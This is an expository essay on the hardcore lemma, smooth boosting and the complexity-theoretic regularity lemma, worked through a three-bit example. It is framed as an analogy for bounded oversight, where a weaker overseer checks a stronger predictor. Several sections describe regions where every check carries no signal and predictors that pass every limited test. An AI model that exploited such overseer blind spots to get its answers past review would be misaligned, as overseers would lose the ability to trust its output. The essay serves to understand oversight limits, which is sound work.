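# Hardcore sets and the limits of bounded oversight

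## What it means for an overseer's judgment to carry no signal

In computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take, a hardcore set is a set of inputs on which no judge in some limited class can answer a yes-or-no question much better than by guessing, even though each input has a definite right answer. Russell Impagliazzo showed in 1995 that if every judge in one class gets at least a small fraction of inputs wrong, the question has a hardcore set for a somewhat weaker class. His judges were Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and his theorem does not cover supervisors or reviewers.

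In bounded oversight, someone with limited skill or time checks the output of a more capable system. The subject is different from Impagliazzo's work but has a similar structure. Suppose a reviewer misjudges one answer in ten. The errors might be scattered, or the reviewer might be guessing blindly on a fifth of the cases and right on the rest. The error rate is the same either way, but in the second case the reviewer's approval carries no information about that fifth. Applying Impagliazzo's mathematics to a reviewer is an interpretation, not a theorem, and it depends on some exact definitions.

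### The setting, with an example small enough to check by hand

Inputs come from a distribution, which is uniform unless stated otherwise. The truth, written g, gives each input x its correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A system also answers yes or no on each input, and a stronger predictor is a system that computes g where the overseer cannot.

The overseer is a class F, the set of all tests or judgments it can carry out. We use a whole class because when a single judge fails, a better method may fix the problem, but when every member of F fails, the overseer has no other method to try. Each member f maps an input to a number from −1 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes), with leanings in between. A leaning r can be read as a randomised vote that comes out yes with probability (1 + r)/2. *On Yao's XOR-Lemma* (Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, 1995) uses this device to turn graded outputs into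 yes-or-no votes.

In the running example, each input consists of three bits, a, b and c, and all eight inputs are equally likely. When a = 0, the correct answer is b. When a = 1, the correct answer is b XOR c, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The overseer may read a and one other bit, so F contains every function of a and b, and every function of a and c. Complexity theorists call a function that depends on at most k of its input bits a k-junta, so the judges in F are 2-juntas.

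| a | b | c | Truth g | Judge 1: answer b | Judge 2: answer b, but reverse it when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 0, right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, right | 0, right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, right | 1, right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 1, right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |

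An overseer who reads b is always right when a = 0. When a = 1, the correct answer flips with c, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so any rule that uses b without c is right exactly half the time. The same is true of any rule that uses c without b. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, even for an overseer who looks at a before choosing which other bit to read. A predictor that reads all three bits is always right.

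### Advantage, correlation, density and hardness

A judge's advantage is its accuracy minus one half on a balanced yes-or-no question, where yes and no are equally common. Judge 1 in the table is right on six of eight inputs, so its advantage is ¼.

Correlation is a closely related quantity that is easier to compute with:

correlation of f with g = average over x of f(x) × (2g(x) − 1)

The factor 2g(x) − 1 rewrites the truth as −1 or 1. For a judge that always gives a firm answer, the product is 1 when judge and truth agree and −1 when they disagree, so the correlation is the probability of agreeing minus the probability of disagreeing, as Goldreich and colleagues note. Judge 1 has correlation 6/8 − 2/8 = ½. Accuracy is always one half plus half the correlation. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) also state this identity for judges with graded outputs in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications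 of Multicalibration*. On a balanced question, advantage is therefore half the correlation. Correlation can also be computed on part of the inputs. Judge 1 has correlation 1 on the half with a = 0 and 0 on the half with a = 1.

A no-signal region is a set of inputs on which every judge in F has an advantage close to zero. In the example, the set where a = 1 is a no-signal region, and the advantage there is exactly zero. Theorems usually include a small tolerance ε, so that no judge in F has accuracy above ½ + ε, which is 51% when ε = 0.01.

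The density of a set is the share of all inputs that it contains, so the region a = 1 has density ½. Some results use a weighted version, in which some inputs of the region count more than others. This version caps the weight of any single input, so that a question can't count as hard because of a handful of awkward inputs. When all N inputs are equally likely to begin with, a distribution over them has density d if it gives no input probability above 1/(dN). Giving each of the four inputs with a = 1 probability ¼ meets the cap for d = ½ exactly. Putting probability ½ on one input would reduce the density to at most ¼.

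Finally, the truth is δ-hard for F if every judge in F is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. The example is ¼-hard. In *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) illustrate mild hardness with a function on which every circuit of a given size errs on at least 1% of inputs, and they point out that different circuits may err on different inputs. Judge 1 and Judge 2 in the table also err on entirely different inputs.

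A region where one judge is at chance may still carry signal for another judge in the class. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) describes how to construct such a region for a single judge: take the inputs the judge gets wrong and add an equal number that it gets right. For Judge 1, this could give the two errors, 101 and 111, together with 000 and 001. Judge 1 is at chance on those four inputs, but Judge 2 gets all four right. On the region a = 1, by contrast, no member of F does better than a coin. Guessing on a region of density 2δ adds δ to the overall error, so this region, with density ½, accounts for the whole error of ¼.

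### Why the question has to be balanced

If the example used AND instead of XOR, the answer when a = 1 would be yes only if b and c were both 1. Three of the four combinations of b and c would then give no, so an overseer who always said "no" would be right 75% of the time when a = 1. Reading b would not improve on this, because the overseer would be right 100% of the time when b = 0 and 50% of the time when b = 1, which also averages 75%. Reading b is still informative, since it separates the certain cases from the uncertain ones, but accuracy alone does not measure that.

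Casacuberta and colleagues give a large-scale case of the same thing. They take a random function that is 1 with probability ¾ on inputs whose first bit is 0, and always 1 on inputs whose first bit is 1. Always answering yes is right about ⅞ of the time, and no circuit of less than exponential size does noticeably better. But a test that reads only the first bit picks out inputs on which yes is more common than average, and the covariance between that bit and the answer is 1/16, which does not shrink as the inputs get longer. So on an unbalanced question, being unable to beat the obvious guess is a weaker condition than having no signal. On a balanced question the two conditions are equivalent, by an old result of Andrew Yao's that a question is maximally hard for a class exactly when the class cannot distinguish the question's answers from fair coin flips.

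The example uses XOR because it keeps the question balanced from every partial view. Nandakumar (2026) makes the related point in *Yao's XOR Lemma* that an XOR depends on all of its inputs, while ORs and ANDs are much easier to get right. The same holds for longer strings. Suppose that when a = 1 the answer were the parity of a hundred bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). An overseer that could read a and ninety-nine of the hundred bits would still be right exactly half the time in those cases.

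### Checking an answer instead of giving one

Real overseers mostly decide whether to accept an answer that somebody else has produced. The definitions cover this with little change. Suppose a checker scores answers between 0 and 1, giving s(x, 1) to the answer yes on input x and s(x, 0) to the answer no. The difference s(x, 1) − s(x, 0) is a judgment about x, and Casacuberta and colleagues use it to pass from tests on questions to tests on question-and-answer pairs. A line of algebra shows that the average score for correct answers exceeds the average score for answers chosen by coin flip by half the correlation between this difference and the truth.

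In the three-bit example, the difference between the scores depends on the same two bits as the scores themselves, so it belongs to F, and its correlation with the truth is zero on the region a = 1. An overseer grading answers in that region gives the same average score to a predictor that reads all three bits as to a coin toss.

### No signal, misleading signal and known uncertainty

Everyday remarks like "the reviewers can't judge these cases" cover at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

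No signal is the one defined above: correlation close to zero, for every member of the class, on the region in question.

A judge's signal is misleading when its verdicts correlate negatively with the truth, so that it does worse than chance. A reviewer who is right on 30% of a balanced set of cases has correlation −0.4 with the truth. Acting on those verdicts as given would be a mistake, but they are still informative, because reversing each one produces a reviewer who is right 70% of the time. Finding out that the verdicts need reversing takes ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained without relying on the overseer's judgment, though a few dozen cases would be enough. When the verdicts carry no signal, reversing them does not help. Many of the theorems assume that F is closed under negation, so that for every judge F also contains the opposite judge. In that case, no judge in F can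 be misleading on a no-signal region, because its opposite would have a positive correlation there.

A judge's answers can carry no signal over a region as a whole and still mislead on part of it. Among the inputs with a = 1, Judge 1 is always right when c = 0 and always wrong when c = 1. Its signal averages to zero over these inputs, and an overseer who sees only a and b cannot tell the two cases apart.

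Uncertainty is known when the overseer can tell that it is in such a region. In the example it can, because it reads a. It could answer b when a = 0 and decline when a = 1. Declining corresponds to outputting 0, and this judge's correlation with the truth is ½, the same as that of Judge 1, which always gives a firm answer. So the correlation does not distinguish a judge that bluffs on half the inputs from one that admits ignorance on them, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the verdicts.

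If the overseer can read only b and not a, its best rule is still to answer b, and its accuracy is still 75%. The inputs with a = 1 are still a no-signal region, but the overseer can no longer tell which inputs those are. It could honestly report 75% confidence in every answer, and that figure would be correct over the long run, but the rule is certain to be right on the half of inputs with a = 0 and no better than a coin toss on the half with a = 1.

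### An idealisation with another origin

A class of tests is a simplified model of an overseer. It has a fixed repertoire, does not tire or learn, and judges one input at a time. People differ from this model in small and large ways, and even the small differences matter. For example, an overseer who submitted the same input twice would soon catch the coin-tossing device, because its answers would disagree, but would not catch a system that followed a fixed wrong rule.

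Impagliazzo's theorem comes from complexity theory, where, as Blanc and colleagues record, it first served as a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma. Roughly, the lemma states that if every small circuit is sometimes wrong about a question, then slightly smaller circuits can do little better than guess at the XOR of the answers to many independent instances of it. Complexity theorists wanted this result for building pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random to small circuits. Goldreich and colleagues, who survey this proof alongside two others, warn that "hard-core" here means a set of inputs, while cryptographers speak of a hard-core predicate, a single yes-or-no property of a secret that stays unpredictable after a one-way function has scrambled the secret.

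Suppose the overseer in the three-bit example receives five independent inputs, reads a and one other bit of each, and must give the XOR of the five correct answers. If all five inputs have a = 0, which happens with probability 1/32, the overseer can be certain of the XOR. If any input has a = 1, the overseer can only guess the answer for that input, and so can only guess the XOR. Its best accuracy is therefore 33/64, or about 51.6%, down from 75% on one input. The argument needs only a fixed region on which every judge is guessing. In the example, that region exists by construction and the bit a labels it, but Impagliazzo had to find one inside an arbitrary hard function.

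## How mild difficulty concentrates into a hardcore set

Judges in the same class can make different mistakes, as Judge 1 and Judge 2 did. Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma nevertheless implies that there is one fixed region on which all the judges do little better than guessing.

The question must be mildly hard for a larger class of judges, F', than the class F that does little better than chance on the region. For a tolerance γ, F' here consists of committees that each poll about log(1/δ)/γ² members of F and answer yes when the share of yes votes passes some threshold. In the form given in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026), the lemma states that if g is δ-hard for F', there is a weighted region of density at least 2δ on which no member of F is right more than ½ + γ of the time.

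An ordinary set can usually replace the weighted region. We can build this set by including each input with probability equal to its weight. If there are enough inputs, the random choice will not give any judge a noticeable edge.

### Why the density is 2δ

Impagliazzo's proof gave a region of density δ. In 2005, Thomas Holenstein raised the density to 2δ, which is essentially the best possible guarantee. Every judge errs on at least a share ½ − γ of the inputs in a no-signal region of density d, so its total error is at least d(½ − γ). If some judge in F errs on only a share δ of all inputs, then d is at most 2δ/(1 − 2γ), which is about 2δ when the tolerance γ is negligible.

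Some questions reach this limit. Suppose 2% of the inputs carry a visible mark, the answer to every unmarked input is no, and no judge or committee can do better than random guessing on the marked ones. The best judge answers no on every unmarked input and is wrong on about half of the marked ones, or 1% of all inputs. The question is therefore 0.01-hard, and its largest no-signal region has density about 0.02.

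### The proof by a game

Impagliazzo's paper also contains a short proof by Noam Nisan, which Vadhan and Zheng (2013) go through in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*. The proof is easiest to follow for density δ. It uses a game in which one player picks a set containing a fraction δ of the inputs and the other picks a judge from F. The second player's payoff is the probability that the judge is right on a random input from the set.

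Both players may randomise. A random choice among sets gives a distribution over inputs that respects the density cap, and Nandakumar (2023) observes in *Impagliazzo hardcore predicate lemma* that every distribution of density δ arises this way. By von Neumann's min-max theorem, there is a value v such that the input player has a distribution on which every judge has accuracy at most v, and the judge player has a distribution over judges whose expected accuracy is at least v on every set.

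If v is at most ½ + γ, the input player's distribution is the region that the lemma promises. If v is larger, the proof uses the lottery to build a committee of judges that decides by majority vote. An input is shaky if a judge drawn from the lottery is right on it with probability at most ½ + γ. The shaky inputs make up less than a share δ of all inputs, because otherwise the input player could have picked them and kept the lottery's success probability to at most ½ + γ. On every other input, a judge drawn from the lottery is right with probability greater than ½ + γ. If the committee has k judges drawn independently from the lottery, its vote is wrong on such an input with probability at most exp(−2γ²k), by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how likely an average is to fall far from its expected value.

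If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, then log(1/δ)/γ² is about 460, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. With 460 judges the bound is exp(−9.2), or about 0.0001, so some draw of 460 judges is wrong on less than 1.01% of the inputs. Getting the error below δ itself by random drawing takes on the order of log(1/(γδ))/γ² judges, or about 690 here. Both numbers are meaningful only up to constant factors.

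Holenstein's improvement changes the last step. Suppose the lottery is guaranteed to beat ½ + γ only on sets of density 2δ. Its chance of being right may then be ½ + γ or less on nearly 2δ of the inputs, and a majority vote could be wrong on most of them. Holenstein instead randomizes the answer when the vote is close, a trick from Leonid Levin's proof of the XOR lemma. The margin on an input is the lottery's chance of being right minus ½, and φ is the largest margin among the worst 2δ share of inputs. When the share of yes votes is ½ + m, the algorithm answers yes with probability ½(1 + m/φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

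Every input outside the worst 2δ fraction has a margin of at least φ, so the hedged vote is always right there. Inside the worst 2δ fraction, the average margin exceeds γ, so the hedged vote is right more than ½(1 + γ/φ) of the time, which is at least ½ + γ because φ cannot exceed ½. The total error is therefore below 2δ(½ − γ), or 0.8% in the worked example. Hedging is the same as drawing the threshold for yes votes at random between ½ − φ and ½ + φ, and some fixed threshold does at least as well as the average one, so the vote doesn't need to be random.

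Gopalan and colleagues trace the factor of two to the relation between a committee's error rate and its hinge loss. Let L be the committee's total leaning, positive for yes. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − L) when the answer is yes and max(0, 1 + L) when the answer is no. They prove that the lowest value any weighted committee can reach for its average hinge loss plus a small penalty on the size of its weights equals the highest density of a no-signal region. A committee that answers yes with probability (1 + L)/2, cut off as before, has an error rate at most half its average hinge loss. So if no committee gets its error rate below δ, none gets its average hinge loss below 2δ, and a no-signal region of density 2δ must exist.

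### The proof by boosting

The game shows that a region or a committee exists without giving a way to find either. Boosting, a technique from machine learning for combining many slightly accurate rules into one accurate rule, does both. Vadhan and Zheng's version goes as follows:

1. Give all inputs equal weight.
2. Look for a judge in F with advantage at least γ on the current weighting. If there is none, stop, because the current weighting is a hardcore distribution.
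3. Add the judge to the committee and slightly reduce the weight of every input it got right.
4. If the weights have become too concentrated, restore density 2δ by moving to the nearest weighting that respects the cap. Then return to step 2.

The weight gradually moves to the inputs that the committee gets wrong, so each new judge has to help on those inputs. If the process runs for about log(1/δ)/γ² rounds without stopping, the committee beats ½ by nearly γ on every distribution of density 2δ. The proof then finishes with the hedged vote, as before.

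The number of rounds comes from a distance argument. Any target distribution of density 2δ is at most log(1/(2δ)) from the uniform distribution, measured by relative entropy. Whenever a new judge does better on the current weighting than on the target, the reweighting moves closer to the target by an amount proportional to the gap, less a small correction. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the gaps cannot stay large for long. Once the gaps are small on average, the committee does almost as well on the target as its members did in their own rounds. This argument also removes the extra logarithm from the 690 above.

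The logarithm depends on measuring distance by relative entropy. The simplest algorithm in Feldman's *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) keeps a running guess with values between −1 and 1, adds a small multiple of any judge that correlates with the remaining error, and cuts off values outside the range. Each successful step reduces the squared distance to the truth by at least 3γ², and that distance starts at no more than 1, so there are at most 1/(3γ²) steps. But this γ is an advantage averaged over all inputs. A judge with advantage 0.1 on a region of density 0.02 has an overall advantage of 0.002, which raises the bound to more than 80,000 steps. For hardcore sets, Feldman uses a different weighting and distance. He also obtains nearly the full density 2δ without Holenstein's hedging, by checking whether the opposite of the committee's verdict correlates with the remaining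 error and, when it does, adding a little of that opposite verdict too.

The cap in step 4 distinguishes smooth boosting from ordinary boosting by limiting the weight on any one example. AdaBoost, by contrast, can put most of its weight on a few examples, which hurts the result if they are mislabelled. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio noticed that the cap is the same requirement as a minimum density for the hardcore set, so a smooth booster that fails has found a hardcore set.

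Boosting can require more labelled examples when it is restricted to smooth distributions. Suppose a learner needs m examples to find a rule with advantage γ on any smooth distribution. Blanc and colleagues construct classes for which reaching 99% accuracy takes about m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and existing smooth boosters achieve this bound. If the learner can find such a rule on every distribution, smooth or not, about m/γ examples are enough. For γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 100m examples in the smooth case and 10m in the general case.

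### A blind region or a committee that works

Applied to oversight, the lemma implies that either there is a set of 2% of the cases on which no individual judge is right more than 60% of the time, or a committee of a few hundred judges is right on at least 99% of all cases. This is a theorem for a fixed class of tests and an analogy for human reviewers.

The good outcome depends on a demanding hypothesis. For every collection of 2% of the cases, including collections no one would think to describe, some reviewer must be right 60% of the time, though it can be a different reviewer for each collection. The reviewers' errors don't have to be independent, but 460 reviewers who share the same habits would not be enough. Nisan's proof draws reviewers at random from a distribution chosen so that they compensate for one another's errors.

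Finding that committee requires ground truth, because boosting depends on knowing which inputs each judge got wrong, including those where the committee is weakest. Vadhan and Zheng make the procedure efficient, given a method that can take labelled samples from any dense distribution and find a judge that does better than chance on it. An organisation whose only source of correct answers is its reviewers can't run the procedure, even when a good committee exists.

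The bad outcome is hard to establish from experience. If one committee of 460 reviewers errs on 3% of cases, another selection of reviewers or another threshold might do better. Only the failure of every committee in F' implies a blind region. Both outcomes can also hold at once. In the three-bit example with δ = ¼, one judge who answers b meets the accuracy target of ¾, yet every judge fails on the region a = 1, which has density ½.

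### Counting votes and combining reports

On the four inputs with a = 1, where the answer is b XOR c, a single judge can only guess, but a vote between two judges does better. Suppose one judge votes yes when b = 1, the other votes yes when c = 1, and the combined answer is yes if either votes yes. That answer is wrong only when b and c are both 1.

No vote gets all four cases right, however many judges there are and however their votes are weighted. Each judge sees only b or only c, so the vote's total is a part that depends on b plus a part that depends on c. To get every case right, the totals for 01 and 10 would both have to pass the threshold while the totals for 00 and 11 did not. This is impossible because the totals for 01 and 10 have the same sum as the totals for 00 and 11, since each sum contains both possible parts for b and both for c.

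If the two judges instead report what they saw, the XOR of their reports gives the right answer in all four cases. A small change extends this to the whole example. One judge reports b, and the other reports c when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The XOR of the two reports is then correct on all eight inputs, and each report is still a function in F.

The three-bit question is hard for individual judges, less hard for committees that vote, and trivial for pairs that share their findings. The best vote is right on seven of the eight inputs, so the question is ⅛-hard for voting committees. The lemma then guarantees a region of density only ¼, while the actual region has density ½. The hinge loss gives the right density. It can be zero when a = 0, and it averages at least 1 when a = 1 by the same adding-up argument. Its overall minimum is ½, which is the density of the region.

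The lemma uses votes because they are enough to prove it, but it doesn't limit what reviewers could do by combining their findings in other ways. A region that is hard for every reviewer working alone may be easy for two reviewers who talk to each other. The lemma shows that a region is hard for teams only if F already contains everything a team can do, in which case F' must contain committees of teams.

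### The loss of strength

For circuits, F and F' differ in the size of the circuits they contain. If every circuit of size s errs on at least a share δ of inputs, the region is hard for circuits of size up to about sγ²/log(1/δ), which is s/460 in the worked case. So if every circuit with a million gates errs on at least 1% of inputs, the lemma gives a region where circuits of about 2,000 gates do little better than guess. It doesn't cover circuits between the two sizes.

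The known proofs all build a large circuit from many small ones, and Chi-Jen Lu, Shi-Chun Tsai and Hsin-Lung Wu showed that any proof of a certain black-box kind must lose a factor of γ² in circuit size. Luca Trevisan asked whether a different kind of proof could avoid this loss or whether it is inherent in the lemma. Blanc and colleagues proved that it is inherent when the densities involved are constant. They showed that there are functions on which every circuit of size s errs on at least 1% of inputs, but for every set of constant density, some circuit of size about γ²s has advantage γ on that set.

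The argument starts from a simple case. Let the truth be the majority of k bits, for a large even k, and let a judge's strength be the number of bits it reads. Every judge that reads k/2 bits is wrong on more than 20% of inputs. On a typical input, the bits that agree with the majority outnumber those that disagree by about √k, and this remains true for most inputs in any set of constant density. On such a set, the average correlation between a bit and the answer is therefore at least of order 1/√k. With γ = 1/√k, this means that for every such set, some judge that reads only γ²k = 1 bit has an advantage of order γ, even though judges that read half the bits still make many mistakes overall. To extend the argument to circuits, each bit is replaced with a complicated function of its own block of fresh inputs, so that a circuit needs extra gates for every bit it uses.

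Kumar found a shorter proof, in which the hard function is a random function of the first k input bits. Almost every such function is hard for all circuits of size about 2^k/k, because there are far more functions than small circuits. A smaller circuit can divide the 2^k settings of these bits into blocks of about 1/γ² and store only the more common answer in each block. A random block of m answers typically departs from an even split by about √m, so the stored answer has an advantage of order 1/√m, or about γ. There are about γ²2^k blocks, which reduces the circuit's size by a factor of about 1/γ². Some distributions could be chosen to defeat this method, so Kumar first scrambles the answers with an easily computed pseudorandom pattern. The result holds for every distribution over the inputs, however few inputs it is concentrated on, provided that s exceeds 1/γ² by a small polynomial factor.

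The factor of 460 is the product of 100, from 1/γ², and 4.6, from log(1/δ). The 100 is unavoidable up to a constant. Kumar notes that it is open whether the 4.6 is also needed.

A strong review process that is wrong on 1% of cases therefore need not have any region where a process of the same strength does no better than chance. Its mistakes may be spread so thinly that even a crude check keeps a small edge over chance on any substantial collection of cases, as a single bit does for the majority function.

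### Questions with more than two answers

Many things an overseer judges are not yes-or-no. Gopalan and colleagues extend the lemma to k possible answers by replacing the reweighting of inputs with a masking channel, which leaves the inputs alone and adds noise to the answers until no judge can tell them from random ones. In the three-bit example, the channel replaces every answer with a coin flip when a = 0 and changes nothing when a = 1. Half of the coin flips match the original answer, so this changes ¼ of all answers, and the judges in F then find no signal anywhere.

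Such a channel shows that a question is hard. Any judge is wrong about half the time on the masked answers, and the channel changed only a share ½ − δ of them, so the judge must be wrong on at least about a share δ of the true answers. The less noise the masking needs, the harder the question. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of ways to measure noise and loss, the least noise needed and the lowest loss that weighted combinations of judges can reach determine each other exactly.

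With two answers this reproduces the familiar lemma. With more than two, high error does not imply a region of pure guesswork. For example, an overseer who can always rule out one wrong option out of four, but has to guess among the other three, is wrong two thirds of the time. Yet there is no region where all four options look equally likely.

Two weaker guarantees still hold when the question is δ-hard. First, some channel masks the answers while keeping each original answer with an average probability of at least 4δ/k. Second, there is an alternative set of answers that no judge in F can distinguish from the true ones and that differs from them on a share of at least kδ/(k − 1). For k = 2 that share is 2δ, and reversing every answer on the hardcore set achieves it. For k = 4 and δ = 0.01 it is about 1.3%.

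Gopalan and colleagues show that, within broad families of losses, one channel is close to the best whichever loss the overseer cares about. The channel is built from a model about log(k)/ε² times as complex as the judges, where ε is the allowed error. Their construction relies on a kind of partition of the inputs that also gives a third way to prove the original lemma, through a simulator of the truth.

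### Outcomes that arrive one at a time

So far the inputs have been fixed in advance. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) instead studies a forecaster that sees one case at a time, states a probability, and then learns the outcome. The sequence can be arbitrary and can react to earlier forecasts. The forecaster can use a class of weak rules.

Their guarantee is a version of the region-or-committee alternative for such a sequence. A rule's edge is its correlation with the outcome under a given weighting. Suppose that every reweighting of the rounds with average weight at least ρ leaves some rule with an edge of at least γ. Then after T rounds, the forecaster's average error, meaning the average gap between its probability and the outcome, is at most the larger of ρ and a term of order 1/(γ²T), ignoring logarithms. Ignoring constants too, this suggests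 that reaching an error of 0.01 with an edge of 0.2 (an advantage of 0.1) takes about 2,500 rounds. The constants in their proof raise this to at least 160,000.

If the error stays high instead, the forecasts and outcomes give a hardcore distribution for the sequence that actually occurred, which weights each round by the gap between its forecast and its outcome. No weak rule has much of an edge under this weighting, because the algorithm keeps the signed gaps nearly uncorrelated with every weak rule. A variant of the algorithm does the same for every stretch of consecutive rounds, so it can show when the weak rules stopped being useful.

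Here "weak-to-strong" has its boosting meaning, which is combining many rules that are each slightly better than chance into one accurate predictor. The correct answers come from the outcomes revealed after every round, not from the weak rules. An overseer whose cases never resolve has no such feedback.

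## What is left over when a predictor passes every limited test

The game and the boosting algorithm both find the hardcore region by searching for inputs on which the judges fail. Another proof of the lemma builds a predictor that no judge can tell from the truth, and then studies the difference between the two. This proof gives an explicit formula for the region and is closer to the oversight problem, where the overseer faces a system whose answers have passed every check.

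### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, boosting, and efficiently simulating every high-entropy distribution*, proved what complexity theorists now call the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Take any class of tests F, any truth g, however complicated, and any tolerance ε. Then there is a simulator h, which assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, such that for every f in F

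average over x of f(x) × (g(x) − h(x)) lies between −ε and ε

The simulator needs only about 1/ε² members of F, combined by simple operations such as sums and thresholds.

A value of h(x) = 0.7 can be read as a randomised answer that is yes 70% of the time. Casacuberta and colleagues explain that, under this reading, the condition means no test in F can distinguish a question paired with its correct answer from the same question paired with an answer drawn from h. If the earlier checker's score difference belongs to F, the checker therefore gives h's answers the same average score as correct answers, to within ε.

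Researchers on fair prediction independently arrived at the same condition, which they call multiaccuracy. Their tests are groups of people, and a multiaccurate predictor of loan repayment gets the average repayment rate right in every group on the list. The word "regularity" comes from graph theory, where Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma splits any large, dense graph into a few parts, with the edges between the parts spread almost as if at random. If g records which pairs of vertices have an edge and each test counts edges between two sets of vertices, the lemma above becomes a weaker version of Szemerédi's, due to Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan.

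The lemma limits how complex h is, but not how hard it is to find. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that learning such an h from labelled examples can be computationally hard even when the true function belongs to F.

### How to build the simulator

The algorithm is a short loop, and it assumes that F is closed under negation.

1. Start with h(x) = ½ for every input.
2. Look for a test f in F for which the average of f × (g − h) is greater than ε. If there is none, stop.
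3. Replace h with h + εf, which raises h where the test leans yes and lowers it where the test leans no.
4. Cut off any value below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, h passes every test, because step 2 found nothing. To see that it does stop, consider the average squared distance between g and h. Before the cut-off, a round changes it as follows:

average of (g − h − εf)² = average of (g − h)² − 2ε × average of f(g − h) + ε² × average of f²

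The middle term subtracts more than 2ε², since the test detected a difference greater than ε. The last term adds at most ε², since f lies between −1 and 1. So each round lowers the squared distance by more than ε². The cut-off cannot raise it, because g always lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question the squared distance starts at ¼ and cannot go below zero, so the loop runs for fewer than 1/(4ε²) rounds. With ε = 0.1 that is fewer than 25 rounds, regardless of the number of inputs or how complicated the truth is.

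*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) gives the argument in nearly this form, with a limit of 1/(3ε²) because it also rounds h to finite precision. Feldman's simplest boosting algorithm, described earlier, is essentially the same loop. Trevisan and colleagues instead let the running total leave the allowed range and cut off only the copy that they compare with the truth. Their h is therefore a single weighted vote with its extremes trimmed, much like the hedged vote in Holenstein's proof. Their argument is longer because the total can drift far outside the range. They add a term for this overflow to the squared distance and still get a limit of about 1/ε² rounds.

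### The loop on three bits

In the three-bit question, the answer is b if a = 0 and b XOR c if a = 1, and h starts at ½ everywhere. When a = 0, one test in F outputs 1 if b = 1 and −1 if b = 0. When a = 1, it outputs 0. This test detects a difference of ½ on half of the inputs and nothing on the rest, so its average is ¼, and no test in F has a higher average.

With ε = 0.1, the loop can apply this test three times. Where a = 0 and b = 1, h rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and where a = 0 and b = 0 it falls to 0.2. The difference on this test is then exactly 0.1, which is within the tolerance, so the loop stops.

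Steps of length ε are shorter than necessary. The squared distance falls most when the step length is the average of f(g − h) divided by the average of f², which here is ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. One step of that length gives h = b when a = 0 and leaves h = ½ when a = 1. The squared distance falls from ¼ to ⅛, and no test in F detects any remaining difference between g and h.

| Inputs (a, b, c) | Truth g | Simulator h | Residue g − h |
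|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010, 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100, 111 | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 101, 110 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The search could have returned Judge 1 instead, which leans towards b on every input and also detects a difference of ¼. The best step is then ¼, which moves h to ¾ or ¼ on all eight inputs, including the four with a = 1, where b carries no signal. The next search detects this mistake with a test that leans towards b when a = 0 and against b when a = 1. A second step of ¼ along that test gives the same h as in the table.

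The residue, g − h, is the part of the truth that the simulator misses. In the example, it is zero wherever a = 0. Where a = 1, it is half the true value, with true values written as −1 or 1, and no test in F correlates with it.

### The residue as a hardcore distribution

Trevisan and colleagues turn the residue into a hardcore distribution by giving each input a weight proportional to the size of its residue, |g − h|. When the truth is yes or no, the sign of the residue is the correct answer, so for every input

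|g − h| × (2g − 1) = g − h

If the answer is yes, both sides equal 1 − h. If the answer is no, both sides equal −h. Multiplying by f and averaging gives the central fact, which Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, prove for a whole family of such weightings:

correlation of f with g under the weighting = average of f(g − h) ÷ average of |g − h|

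The numerator is at most ε because h passes every test, and the hardness of g keeps the denominator from being small. A rule that answers yes with probability h is wrong on each input with probability |g − h|, so its error rate is the average of |g − h|. As with the hedged vote, answering yes exactly when h exceeds some fixed threshold does at least as well. This threshold rule is a moderate combination of members of F, so it belongs to F'. If g is δ-hard for F', the threshold rule is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the inputs, so the average of |g − h| is at least δ.

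On the weighted inputs, no test in F can then have a correlation with the truth above ε/δ, or an accuracy above ½ + ε/(2δ). In the example, the correlation is 0 ÷ ¼ = 0.

To match the earlier target, with δ = 0.01 and no judge right more than 60% of the time, ε has to be 0.002. The loop may then take up to 62,500 rounds, compared with a committee of about 460 in the boosting proof. The truth must be hard for a correspondingly larger class F', so this version of the lemma needs a stronger hardness assumption. But it gives a formula for the region, so anyone who has h and the correct answer to an input can calculate how much that input counts without solving a game.

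### Where the factor of two comes from

Each weight |g − h| is at most 1 and the weights average at least δ, so no input has probability greater than 1/(δN). By the earlier definition, the distribution has density at least δ. Impagliazzo's original result gives the same density, which is half of Holenstein's.

In the three-bit example the average weight is ¼, which equals δ. None of the weights is above ½, so all of them can be doubled. Doubling leaves the distribution unchanged and raises the average weight to ½, so the density is 2δ.

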